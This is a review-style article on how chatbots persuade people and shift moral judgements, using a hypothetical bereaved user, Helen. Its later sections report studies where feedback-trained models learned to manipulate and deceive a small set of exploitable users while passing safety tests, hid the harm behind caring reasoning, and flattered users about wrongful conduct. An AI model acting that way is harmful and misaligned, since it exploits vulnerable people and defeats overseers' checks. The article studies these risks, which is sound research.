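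Participants' decisions did not differ detectably between versions. In every group, including the one that talked to the plain assistant, between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. A chatbot can evidently talk many people out of following experts, at least in a fictional case, without knowing anything about them in advance. But the experiment tested only an open and rather clumsy change of framing. An assistant that quietly chose different reasons for different people might persuade more of them.

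### The withdrawn experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to test personalisation outside the laboratory. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they ran accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Language models wrote the comments without the users' knowledge. For some comments, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. Some comments included an invented personal history, such as working as a trauma counsellor or surviving rape.

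After the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, many users were angry and the researchers decided not to publish. In a draft summary, the researchers had claimed that the comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did, and that personalised comments did about as well as generic ones. These findings would fit the other results, but nobody has reviewed the full analysis, and the invented life stories may have made the comments more persuasive. The experiment is better known as an example of research without consent than for its findings on tailoring.

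### How chatbots beat expert persuaders

If personal information adds so little, something else must explain why chatbots persuade so well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation by comparing models with some of the best human persuaders. These included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The models, which were instructed to provide information, still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters.

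The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers therefore tested a version of the AI restricted to human message length and speed. They also brought back 43 of the debaters after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The unrestricted AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The difference between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

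Restricting the length and speed of the AI's messages cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants then rated its arguments as weaker and felt that they had learned less. They also felt less understood, but that drop was only about half as large. Because the experiment restricted length and speed together, it can't show which mattered more. But the number of claims also predicted persuasion well among human persuaders, which suggests that the amount of information was the main cause.

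The human persuaders' accounts of their methods also give little support to tailoring. They reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than those in which they relied on facts.

In another experiment, the researchers measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The researchers had instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Asking for a donation is closer to moral advice than debating policy is, and here too the AI did well with a strategy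 that did not depend on a profile of the donor.

Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

### More claims, more errors

The claims that make a chatbot persuasive are not always true. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims with a language model they had tested against professional fact-checkers. When they told one version of GPT-4o to use plenty of information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 claims per conversation on average, and nearly 30% of those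 were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conversations.

False claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a side effect of saying so much. But people are bad at noticing them. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether the other person felt lied to (.05).

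These results weaken the case for treating tailoring as the main danger. An assistant that knew nothing about Helen's guilt or her faith could still overwhelm her with statistics about falls, night-time wandering and the cost of care, and she would probably not notice which ones were wrong.

### Why the results differ

The two best-known figures measure different things. The 81.2% comes from comparing GPT-4 that had personal facts with ordinary people who had none and were often arguing for a side they didn't believe in. The 0.43 points comes from comparing conversations with a language model that differed only in whether the model used personal information. The closest match in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues is the comparison between GPT-4 with personal facts and GPT-4 without them, which gave a much less certain result.

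Sample size probably explains some of the remaining difference between the results. Estimates from small experiments vary a lot by chance, and only large estimates reach statistical significance, so a significant result from a small experiment is likely to exaggerate the true effect. With about 150 people in each group, Salvi and colleagues would rarely have detected a benefit as small as the one in Hackenburg's study. Their data are still compatible with a benefit that small, although the comparison is rough because they measured a rise in odds and Hackenburg's study measured a change on a 100-point scale.

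Message length may also matter. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of the three stages, so it could make only a few points in the whole debate. Knowing someone's age or politics then helps it choose which points to make. A model that writes 300 words at a time can include nearly all the relevant points, and the reader will probably find one that convinces her. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why the number of claims predicts persuasion. The length explanation would also fit Salvi and colleagues' suspicion that personal facts changed which issues GPT-4 raised.

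If this is right, a long answer achieves some of the effect of tailoring without any personal information, and a profile would help most where answers have to be short, such as in a spoken conversation. Testing this would require an experiment that varies both message length and personal information, and none of the experiments described here did so. The earlier study by Hackenburg and Margetts fits the idea less well, because a single written message also has limited room, yet targeting made it no more persuasive by any measurable amount.

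The biggest gap in the evidence is that these experiments mostly gave the models demographic facts and political opinions, rather than other kinds of personal information. Yazan and colleagues cite Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz's argument that tailoring to such facts should work only if they matter to the person, and that personality or moral values would be a better basis. Salvi and colleagues also expect personality traits and moral values to produce stronger effects. This is reasonable, but the evidence that matching messages to personality persuades people comes mainly from their ratings of advertisements.

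Newer experiments have moved towards psychological information. *LLM Wardens* (2026) gave a manipulative chatbot the Big Five personality scores of the people it was trying to mislead, but with only 120 participants, the study was unlikely to detect a benefit as small as half a percentage point. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments on charitable giving that varied how emotional a chatbot's language was and what personality it expressed. These changes affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations. The experiments varied the chatbot's manner but did not fit its arguments to the user's personality.

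The effect of a chatbot's long-term memory is even harder to study. A commercial assistant may have months of someone's conversations, while the participants in these experiments were strangers to the chatbot and usually talked to it for less than 15 minutes. Even the Google DeepMind trial in which a chatbot received a running summary of earlier conversations lasted only five days. An average benefit of 0.43 points for political information is therefore a poor guide to what an assistant could do with Helen's account of the night her mother fell. The average can also be small when the effect on a few people is large, and the few who matter most here are people in grief or distress.

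### Adapting without a profile

All of these chatbots could tailor their arguments to some extent, even those that had no personal information at the start, because a chatbot can base its replies on what the user has already written. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for persuasive dialogue, contains several examples. In one, the person being persuaded complained that protests block traffic and bother his friends. The model inferred that practical considerations would persuade him better than principles, so it switched to describing what protests achieve. In another, the model noticed that the person was a lab technician and helped her to separate metaphor from literal fact.

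The experiments therefore measure what extra information adds to a conversation that already allows tailoring. For the simplest personalisation in Hackenburg's 2025 study, the model received the participant's opinion and her reasons for it. Many people would state both in their first message anyway. Having this information at the start gave the model a head start of one or two replies, so the small benefit isn't surprising.

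To measure the effect of tailoring alone, researchers would need a comparison chatbot that answered questions but ignored everything it learned about the person. The closest comparison in these studies is a fixed message. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Some of this advantage may come from adapting to the user. But a conversation also has room for many more claims, and the poor results of deep canvassing suggest that drawing out someone's views first doesn't help much by itself.

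A rule that denied Helen's assistant its stored records would not stop it from tailoring its advice. If she wrote, "I was asleep when Mum fell, and I can't let that happen to Dad," it could infer her guilt from that message and tailor its first reply accordingly.

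## Do people's moral judgements change when a chatbot advises them?

In experiments, people's moral judgements move readily towards a chatbot's advice, even when everyone gets the same advice. Most of the persuasion experiments described so far dealt with politics, products or charities. Moral advice could have met more resistance, because people hold their moral convictions firmly and may doubt that a machine should advise them on right and wrong.

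### Verdicts with and without reasons

In December 2022, soon after its release, ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one life to save five and sometimes against, although the questions differed only in their wording. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, showed people one of its answers before asking for their own view. Among those who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% approved of pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley after reading advice in favour of the sacrifice, compared with 25% after reading advice against it. Participants also underestimated how much the advice had influenced them.

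A later experiment by Krügel and colleagues, with 1,269 participants, gave much the same result. The researchers showed some participants ChatGPT's verdict without its argument. They also told some that the advice came from a moral advisor, without mentioning ChatGPT. The table shows how many people in each group thought it right to push the stranger.

| Named source | Argument included | Approved after advice to sacrifice | Approved after advice against |
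|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

The advice made a large difference in every row, but neither the argument nor the named source made a statistically significant difference. Participants found ChatGPT's advice more plausible when it came with reasons (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.29 without them), but they were no more likely to follow it.

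Krügel and colleagues think that people follow advice on a dilemma because it relieves them of a hard choice, and that they look for a justification afterwards. People who followed the advice rated the same text as more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT than when they thought it came from a moral advisor. The researchers suggest that these people gave higher ratings to make up for ChatGPT's lack of moral authority. This explanation fits the data, but nobody measured whether the advice brought any relief.

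The later experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how far each piece of advice moved people from what they would otherwise have said. Most people oppose pushing the stranger when nobody advises them, so the advice to sacrifice him probably had the larger effect. The researchers also excluded anyone who could not afterwards identify the advisor and the advice. That makes sense for their question, but the percentages therefore describe people who had paid attention to the advice. Participants also didn't have to live with the outcome, as Helen would if she moved her father into a care home.

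*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports a similar effect. In two studies with 1,925 people, ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's did, though decisions based on negative emotions were harder to shift. People who were more afraid of making a wrong decision were easier to influence, but trust in AI made no difference. An advisor with data on this fear could predict which users were likely to be swayed, even if it gave them all the same argument.

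According to a published summary of *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI, but still tended to adjust their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to moral rules.

### When the reasons are absurd

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday moral dilemmas, which are closer than trolley problems to what people ask chatbots about. Participants in the first study rated human advisors as more trustworthy than language models but found both equally persuasive. In the third study, a model gave good reasons for its recommendation, no reasons, or patently absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, as in the trolley experiment, but absurd reasons seemed to make people less willing to follow the advice.

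People apparently read the reasons, but only to check for serious flaws. A chatbot can pass this check by giving a decent argument or no argument at all. The results also suggest that people check each answer separately and take little account of how good the chatbot's earlier advice was.

Landes and colleagues distinguish being convinced by a model's reasons from deferring to the model. Being convinced can help a person grow morally and intellectually, while deferring can prevent or even reverse that growth. Both can produce the same change in a rating, so an experiment that records only whether people came to agree can't show whether an argument helped them understand the question.

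If a verdict with good reasons changes people's judgements no more than a bare verdict does, tailoring the reasons to the reader may not add much either. This is most plausible when someone reads a single answer about a case she has no settled view on. In the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, people usually had an opinion already, and the amount of information they were given made a clear difference.

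### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations instead of single answers. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, had an average age of 23. Each read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral the behaviour was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. After each description they spoke to a chatbot for five minutes, reading its replies on a screen, and then gave both ratings again.

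In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot received the participant's first rating and tried to move her towards the other side of the scale. If she had given more than 5, it raised excuses, such as pressure on the wrongdoer or the chance to put things right. If she had given less than 5, it brought up foreseeable harm and the duties of the wrongdoer's role. If she had given 5, the direction was random. Its instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and forbade it to reveal which way it was pushing. In the other four rounds, a neutral chatbot talked about harmless subjects, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

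Immorality ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. When it argued for a stricter view, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. These figures come from only 26 people, because many participants had not given any rating below 5. When it argued for leniency, the average among the 47 people who completed the follow-up fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings in the neutral rounds did not change significantly. Views on punishment changed much less consistently, perhaps because the researchers had told the chatbot to try to change only the immorality rating.

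Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the attempt to influence them. They may be right, but the ratings are only indirect evidence, because someone can notice that a chatbot is trying to influence them and still like it. Teng and colleagues don't report asking participants whether they thought the chatbot had tried to influence them.

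A bigger problem is that the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which is also how they would tend to drift without any persuasion. A very high rating is often partly the result of an accident, such as a careless reading or a bad mood, and the same person's next rating will tend to be closer to her usual one, an effect called regression to the mean.

Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at high and low starting ratings in the neutral rounds. Neither group changed significantly during the five-minute chat, while the ratings the chatbot tried to change did. The immediate effect therefore looks real, although the shift towards leniency was only just significant in this comparison (P = 0.045).

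The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the following two weeks, high ratings from the neutral rounds fell significantly, while ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But if the neutral-round ratings were falling towards the lowered ones, the difference between them was shrinking. To test whether the effect lasted, one would have to compare the full change from first rating to last in both sets of rounds, matched for starting rating, and the paper doesn't report this.

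The paper reports an overall index of persuasion, which was higher for the persuasive chatbot at both points, but regression to the mean would raise this index more for the persuasive chatbot than for the neutral one. In the persuasive rounds, any move in the chatbot's direction counted as a success, whether up or down, while in the neutral rounds, rises and falls could cancel out.

Over the two weeks, the average ratings moved slightly further in the chatbot's direction. The paper describes this as the effect growing stronger, but the differences between the immediate and later ratings were not statistically significant. Because the neutral chatbot never mentioned the moral scenario, the experiment also can't separate the effect of the chatbot's pushing from the effect of thinking about the case for five minutes.

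### A rule-based and a utilitarian chatbot

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, randomly assigned the direction of a chatbot's moral advice. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one arguing from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about more good, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone's well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

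The researchers measured the change with a method called process dissociation. A person who refuses to harm someone in a dilemma may be following a rule, or may think the harm would not do enough good. Counting refusals can't separate these motives, so the method uses two kinds of dilemma. In ten of them, the harmful act would produce more good overall, and it is right under one of the two moral theories but wrong under the other. In the other ten, a similar act would achieve much less, and it is wrong under both theories.

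A utilitarian refuses in the second kind but not in the first. The strength of someone's utilitarian inclination, U, is therefore the difference between two proportions:

U = P(refuse when the benefit is small) − P(refuse when the benefit is large)

When the benefit is large, a person refuses only if the utilitarian inclination does not decide the matter and the rule-based one, D, does. The probability of refusing is then (1 − U) × D, which gives

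D = P(refuse when the benefit is large) / (1 − U)

Someone who refuses in nine of the ten small-benefit dilemmas and six of the ten large-benefit ones has a U of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a D of 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. If her refusals in the large-benefit dilemmas later fall to three, U doubles to 0.6, while D falls only to 0.75. Her judgements would then have changed mostly because she cared more about consequences, and only slightly because she respected the rule less.

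In this first experiment, each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Lyu and colleagues report the difference between the two groups as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals vary). Right after the conversations, d was 0.90 for rule-based inclination and 0.98 for utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the figures had fallen to 0.53 and 0.73 respectively. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.90 means that the average person in the higher group scored above about 82% of the lower group, and a d of 0.53 means above about 70%.

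These are large effects for a single session, but each figure is the difference between two groups that the chatbots had pushed in opposite directions. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, the rule-based chatbot raised rule-based inclination by d = 0.77, and the utilitarian one raised utilitarian inclination by d = 0.67. This time the rule-based chatbot also weakened utilitarian inclination, by d = 0.75. The second experiment had no later follow-up.

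Lyu and colleagues believe people had internalised the chatbot's principles, since the effects lasted two weeks. However, participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time. Someone who had agreed with the chatbot that a particular act was wrong may have remembered her verdict without adopting the principle behind it. Using new dilemmas at the final stage would have better tested whether people had adopted the principles.

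Participants in the second experiment also answered some new questions in the same session, giving their views on 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and the death penalty. People with a stronger rule-based inclination tended to be less willing to vote for the policies. From this, Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot, by strengthening that inclination, lowered voting intentions for each policy by 0.2 to 0.5 of a point on a seven-point scale. They found no such effect for the utilitarian chatbot. The estimate is less certain than the experiment's main result because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random but not the inclinations. People with strong rule-based inclinations may differ from others in ways that also affect their politics.

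Everyone in the same group talked to a chatbot with the same principles, whatever their own personality or values. Lyu and colleagues leave to future research whether people with different personalities, thinking styles or politics respond differently.

### Five days of personalised relationship advice

In the Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut and colleagues varied the information the chatbot had about people's psychology. The 992 participants talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Some groups used a chatbot that had a survey profile or a memory of earlier sessions, while a comparison group used one that started afresh every day. Some of the topics had a moral side, such as how to forgive someone who had hurt them or how to have a difficult but necessary conversation.

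The profile was far more detailed than the demographic facts used in most political experiments. It covered the Big Five traits, moral foundations, other personal values, politics and goals for the next five years. It also covered events of the past year, including divorce, job loss, a relative's serious illness and the start of therapy. The researchers told the chatbot to use relevant details subtly and not to reveal that it had the profile. Its task was to help people explore the topic without arguing for a particular conclusion.

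Participants with a personalised chatbot were at first less willing to follow its advice. After each session, all participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they would act on the chatbot's advice. On the first day, the survey group scored 0.39 points lower than the group without personalisation, and the memory group 0.34 points lower. Willingness then rose in all three groups, fastest in the survey group. At the estimated rate, the survey group would have made up about half of the difference by the fifth day.

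Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them before they have built rapport. The memory group's results make this doubtful, because its chatbot had no memories to use on the first day. It had only the personalisation instructions that the survey group's chatbot also had. The drop was nearly the same size in both groups, so these instructions may explain most of it, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote.

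The researchers also tested whether people relied too much on AI. At the end of the trial, participants listed uses for a paperclip, expecting to earn a bonus for each one that was physically possible. An assistant offered 20 suggestions, half of them impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. People who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than other participants did. The memory group accepted on average about 0.5 more of the possible suggestions, which doesn't suggest blind trust. However, this task may not predict whether people would defer to a chatbot on personal questions, such as those about their marriage.

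The results on disclosure matter more for tailoring, since a chatbot can use whatever people tell it. The three groups did not differ in how intimate they thought their conversations were. But when a language model counted the personal facts, feelings, opinions and experiences in participants' messages, the count rose faster from day to day in the memory group. Averaged over the five days, the memory group made 3.34 disclosures and the group without personalisation made 3.04, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. A chatbot with memory may therefore lead people to disclose more without noticing, although this evidence is tentative.

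Personalisation had no detectable effect on how close people felt to the chatbot, how creepy they found it or whether they regretted sharing information. After five days, participants in all groups were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking friends or experts. The survey group was more comfortable asking experts than the group without personalisation was. So a detailed profile did not draw people away from human advice in this trial, and may have made them more open to it.

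The trial didn't measure moral judgements, so it doesn't show whether personalisation changes them. Also, people who say they would act on advice may not do so. However, Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

### The missing experiment

None of the experiments described here compared moral advice tailored to the user's psychology with untailored moral advice. The DeepMind trial compared chatbots with and without a psychological profile, but it did not measure moral judgements. Teng and colleagues suggest that the effects they found may have lasted because chatbots can tailor arguments so precisely. However, they had no untailored version for comparison, and their participants filled in a personality questionnaire only after the conversations.

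An experiment to fill this gap could use questions that people face in their own lives, such as whether to lend money to an unreliable brother. Participants would first give their judgement and answer questionnaires about their values and personality. The researchers would then choose at random which conclusion the chatbot argues for, regardless of the participant's first judgement, so that they would not mistake regression to the mean for persuasion.

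One group would hear a good generic argument, a second would hear one tailored to their circumstances, and a third would hear one tailored to both their circumstances and their psychology. A fourth group would discuss the question with a chatbot that took no side, to measure the effect of discussion alone. The arguments would need to be the same length and contain the same number of factual claims, because otherwise a tailored argument might be more persuasive just because it was more informative.

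Researchers would need to test the purpose of the tailoring separately. They would tell the chatbot to use the profile to win agreement from some participants and to explain the considerations on both sides to others. Since a change in judgement would not be enough to tell the results apart, participants would also have to give the best reasons against their own conclusion, judge some new cases and say a few weeks later whether they still stood by their decision.

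Such an experiment would need many participants if tailoring adds as little to the effect of moral advice as personal information seems to add to political persuasion. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.1. Lyu and colleagues had groups of 60 and 64 in their first experiment.

Guilt and grief would be the hardest to study. An ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers use a bereaved woman's guilt to push her towards a randomly chosen conclusion about her father's care. Even without any such aim, the DeepMind team's chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotional in a pilot with 119 people, and the team rewrote its instructions to prevent this. Researchers could study milder feelings, such as guilt about a forgotten birthday, or give everybody the same argument and see whether recently bereaved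 people respond differently. Neither approach would give a reliable estimate of how Helen would react to the argument about the stairs.

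## Can a chatbot learn a user's weaknesses and exploit them without being told to?

In most experiments on personalisation, researchers gave the chatbot facts about the user and told it how to use them. A commercial assistant has to form its own picture of someone like Helen, and a responsible developer would not tell it to use her guilt against her. It could still do so if it recognised signs of guilt in her messages and its training had rewarded answers that work on people who show those signs.

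### How a chatbot gets to know its user

The simplest way for a chatbot to learn a user's weaknesses is from what the user says. People who ask for moral advice usually have to explain their situation, and in doing so they often mention what hurts most. An assistant with a memory feature keeps a few details from earlier conversations and adds them to later ones, so Helen's remark about the night her mother fell may come up again months afterwards.

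Some assistants also draw on linked accounts. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) note in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that Google's Gemini can use a person's entire web search history and that the Meta AI app draws on Facebook and Instagram activity. An assistant with such access could learn of a death the user had never mentioned to it.

A model can also infer personal details that nobody has told it. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked language models to infer attributes such as income and location from people's Reddit posts. The best model was right up to 85% of the time with one guess and 95% with three. It cost about a hundredth as much as having people do the same task and took about a 240th of the time. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the test used 520 profiles that people had labelled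 by hand for eight attributes. The scores therefore measure how often a model agreed with careful human readers, who may sometimes have been wrong.

Personality is harder to infer. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) found that a GPT-4 chatbot could estimate people's Big Five traits with moderate accuracy when it steered the conversation towards that goal. When it behaved like an ordinary assistant, the average correlation between its estimates and people's questionnaire scores fell to .117. The correlation was .209 for the trait it judged best and about zero for the one it judged worst.

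A correlation of .117 is very low. If scores follow a bell curve, a model this accurate would place a user on the correct side of the average about 54 times out of 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. A profile built on such guesses would often be wrong, although newer models with months of conversation to draw on may do better.

Jain and colleagues tested whether models could infer people's political views from longer records of chatbot use. They asked 38 American students to use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, which produced about 90 queries per student. Two models then inferred each student's views from the record. The students judged GPT-4.1 Mini's inferences somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%.

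None of these studies tested whether a model can detect grief, guilt or loneliness, which users are more likely to mention than their personality traits.

### Reading the body

A chatbot could learn things its user hasn't said from headsets and watches. In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the model received their heart rate and pupil size after each turn. Its instructions were to infer their state, adapt its tone and not mention the signals. The participants didn't learn about this until halfway through the session.

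Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the conversations with it as more persuasive, averaging 3.75 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.33 for those without. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved towards the chatbot's side in 25 of the 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of the 46 without. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had sensing. After the researchers disclosed the sensing, the difference in ratings nearly vanished, though there was no clear sign that the effect of sensing on opinions had changed. But disclosure always came halfway through, so its effect can't be separated from that of tiredness or practice.

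A preliminary test in the same paper suggests that the model relied on being given the signals and told to use them, rather than sensing weakness on its own. The researchers generated replies with and without the signals, and with and without the instruction to use them. Four judges who didn't know which replies were which looked for signs that the model had adapted to the person's emotions. They found such signs in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both the signals and the instruction, in 38 when it had only the instruction, in 7 when it had only the signals, and in 18 when it had neither.

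GPT-4 Turbo barely used the signals until it was told to. In the main experiment, the researchers added and removed the signals and the instruction together, so some of the extra persuasion may have come from the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo was also not trained to exploit such signals, and a model that had learned from experience that a racing heart makes people easier to persuade might behave differently.

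### How approval can produce targeting

Training can teach a model to treat people differently without anyone asking for that. Developers often train a chatbot on people's reactions to its answers. They used to rely mainly on paid reviewers, but users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, cost nothing to collect.

A model answers similar messages in slightly different ways, partly at random, and users approve of some answers more than others. The developer adjusts the model to make the approved kind of answer more likely, releases the new version and collects more reactions. The adjustment depends on the conversation as well as the answer, so if people who mention a recent death approve of one sort of advice and everyone else approves of another, the model can learn to give each group the advice it likes. The developer does not have to single out bereaved users for this to happen,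 and may not know that the model treats them differently.

It doesn't help that such users are rare. Suppose that 2 users in 100 approve only of a harmful answer and the other 98 approve only of a good one. A model that always gives the good answer gets 98 approvals. A model that can tell the two kinds apart and gives each the answer they like gets all 100. Training for approval therefore favours the model that harms the 2, provided that their messages contain some clue to which kind they are.

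In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its maker had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play its users and rate its answers. In one setting, the users talked to it as they would to a therapist, about temptations such as drugs, theft or violence. Some gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them to give in.

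When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it within a few rounds of training. When Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users easy to exploit in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and kept giving the others sound advice. The background descriptions of the exploitable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to recognise, but the researchers report that the result did not depend on this particular clue.

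Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal the problem. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored no worse on them than the original, since these tests rarely contain the clues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to change the model's behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's test scores, which could give a developer false confidence.

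Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in a travel-booking setting it led to subtler deception. The chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip, whereas without the filter it had learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have settled the question either. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the text nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. Such text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Still, anyone who checked Helen's assistant for a stated plan to exploit her might find only expressions of concern.

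The experiment shows that training for approval can lead a chatbot to target users who reliably reward harmful behavior. It doesn't show how often real users do that, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real people react this way. They also cite work by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people rating them. But those models had no information about individual raters, so they couldn't target them individually.

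### What real people reward

Records of real people's choices between chatbot answers support the worry only in part. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of such choices. They used a language model to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They then took how often people chose the answer that agreed with the user more and subtracted how often people chose the one that agreed less.

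The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a collection made by paid workers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple explanation that models flatter people because raters generally like flattery.

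The results change when only mistaken moral or interpersonal claims are counted. In Chatbot Arena, people favored the more agreeable answer to these claims by 23.4 points. Paid workers favored it by 3.4 points, and people in the five-country collection slightly preferred disagreement. Chatbot Arena is probably the closest of the three to a thumbs-up button in a commercial app, because its voters judge answers to questions they chose themselves. A developer who relied on feedback like this could well teach a model to agree with people who are wrong about their own conduct.

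People also think better of a chatbot that agrees with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 participants discussed a topic for up to five minutes with an assistant that took a randomly chosen side and had an extraverted or introverted manner. They rated the assistant as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. A matching personality had little or no effect on these ratings, except that introverts trusted the introverted assistant less.

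If these ratings resemble the feedback developers collect, training a chatbot for approval would do more to fit its verdict to the user's opinion than to match the user's personality. Without being told to, the advisor would first learn to agree with Helen about her father, whichever way she leans.

Developers can also create this pressure with good intentions. They sometimes have one model grade another's answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write such criteria for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The supportiveness criteria rewarded answers to users that "validate their views". A small model trained for 1,000 steps on criteria that favoured these qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite criteria. The difference is modest, and the researchers had picked the 20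 qualities most likely to cause it. Twenty random qualities produced differences in both directions.

### Flattering verdicts

Sycophancy is a crude way to tailor a verdict to the user, and it requires no profile of them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common sycophancy is in advice and how it affects the people who receive it.

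Researchers first gave 11 widely used models thousands of descriptions of things people had done or were thinking of doing. The models endorsed these actions 49% more often than human advisers did. Some descriptions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and the researchers used only posts where the community had decided that the writer was. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases, although Reddit's majority is not always right. Nobody had told the models to flatter anyone, so this part of the study shows what they did on their own.

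Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set up one version of the chatbot to be sycophantic about as often as commercial models are, and another not to be sycophantic.

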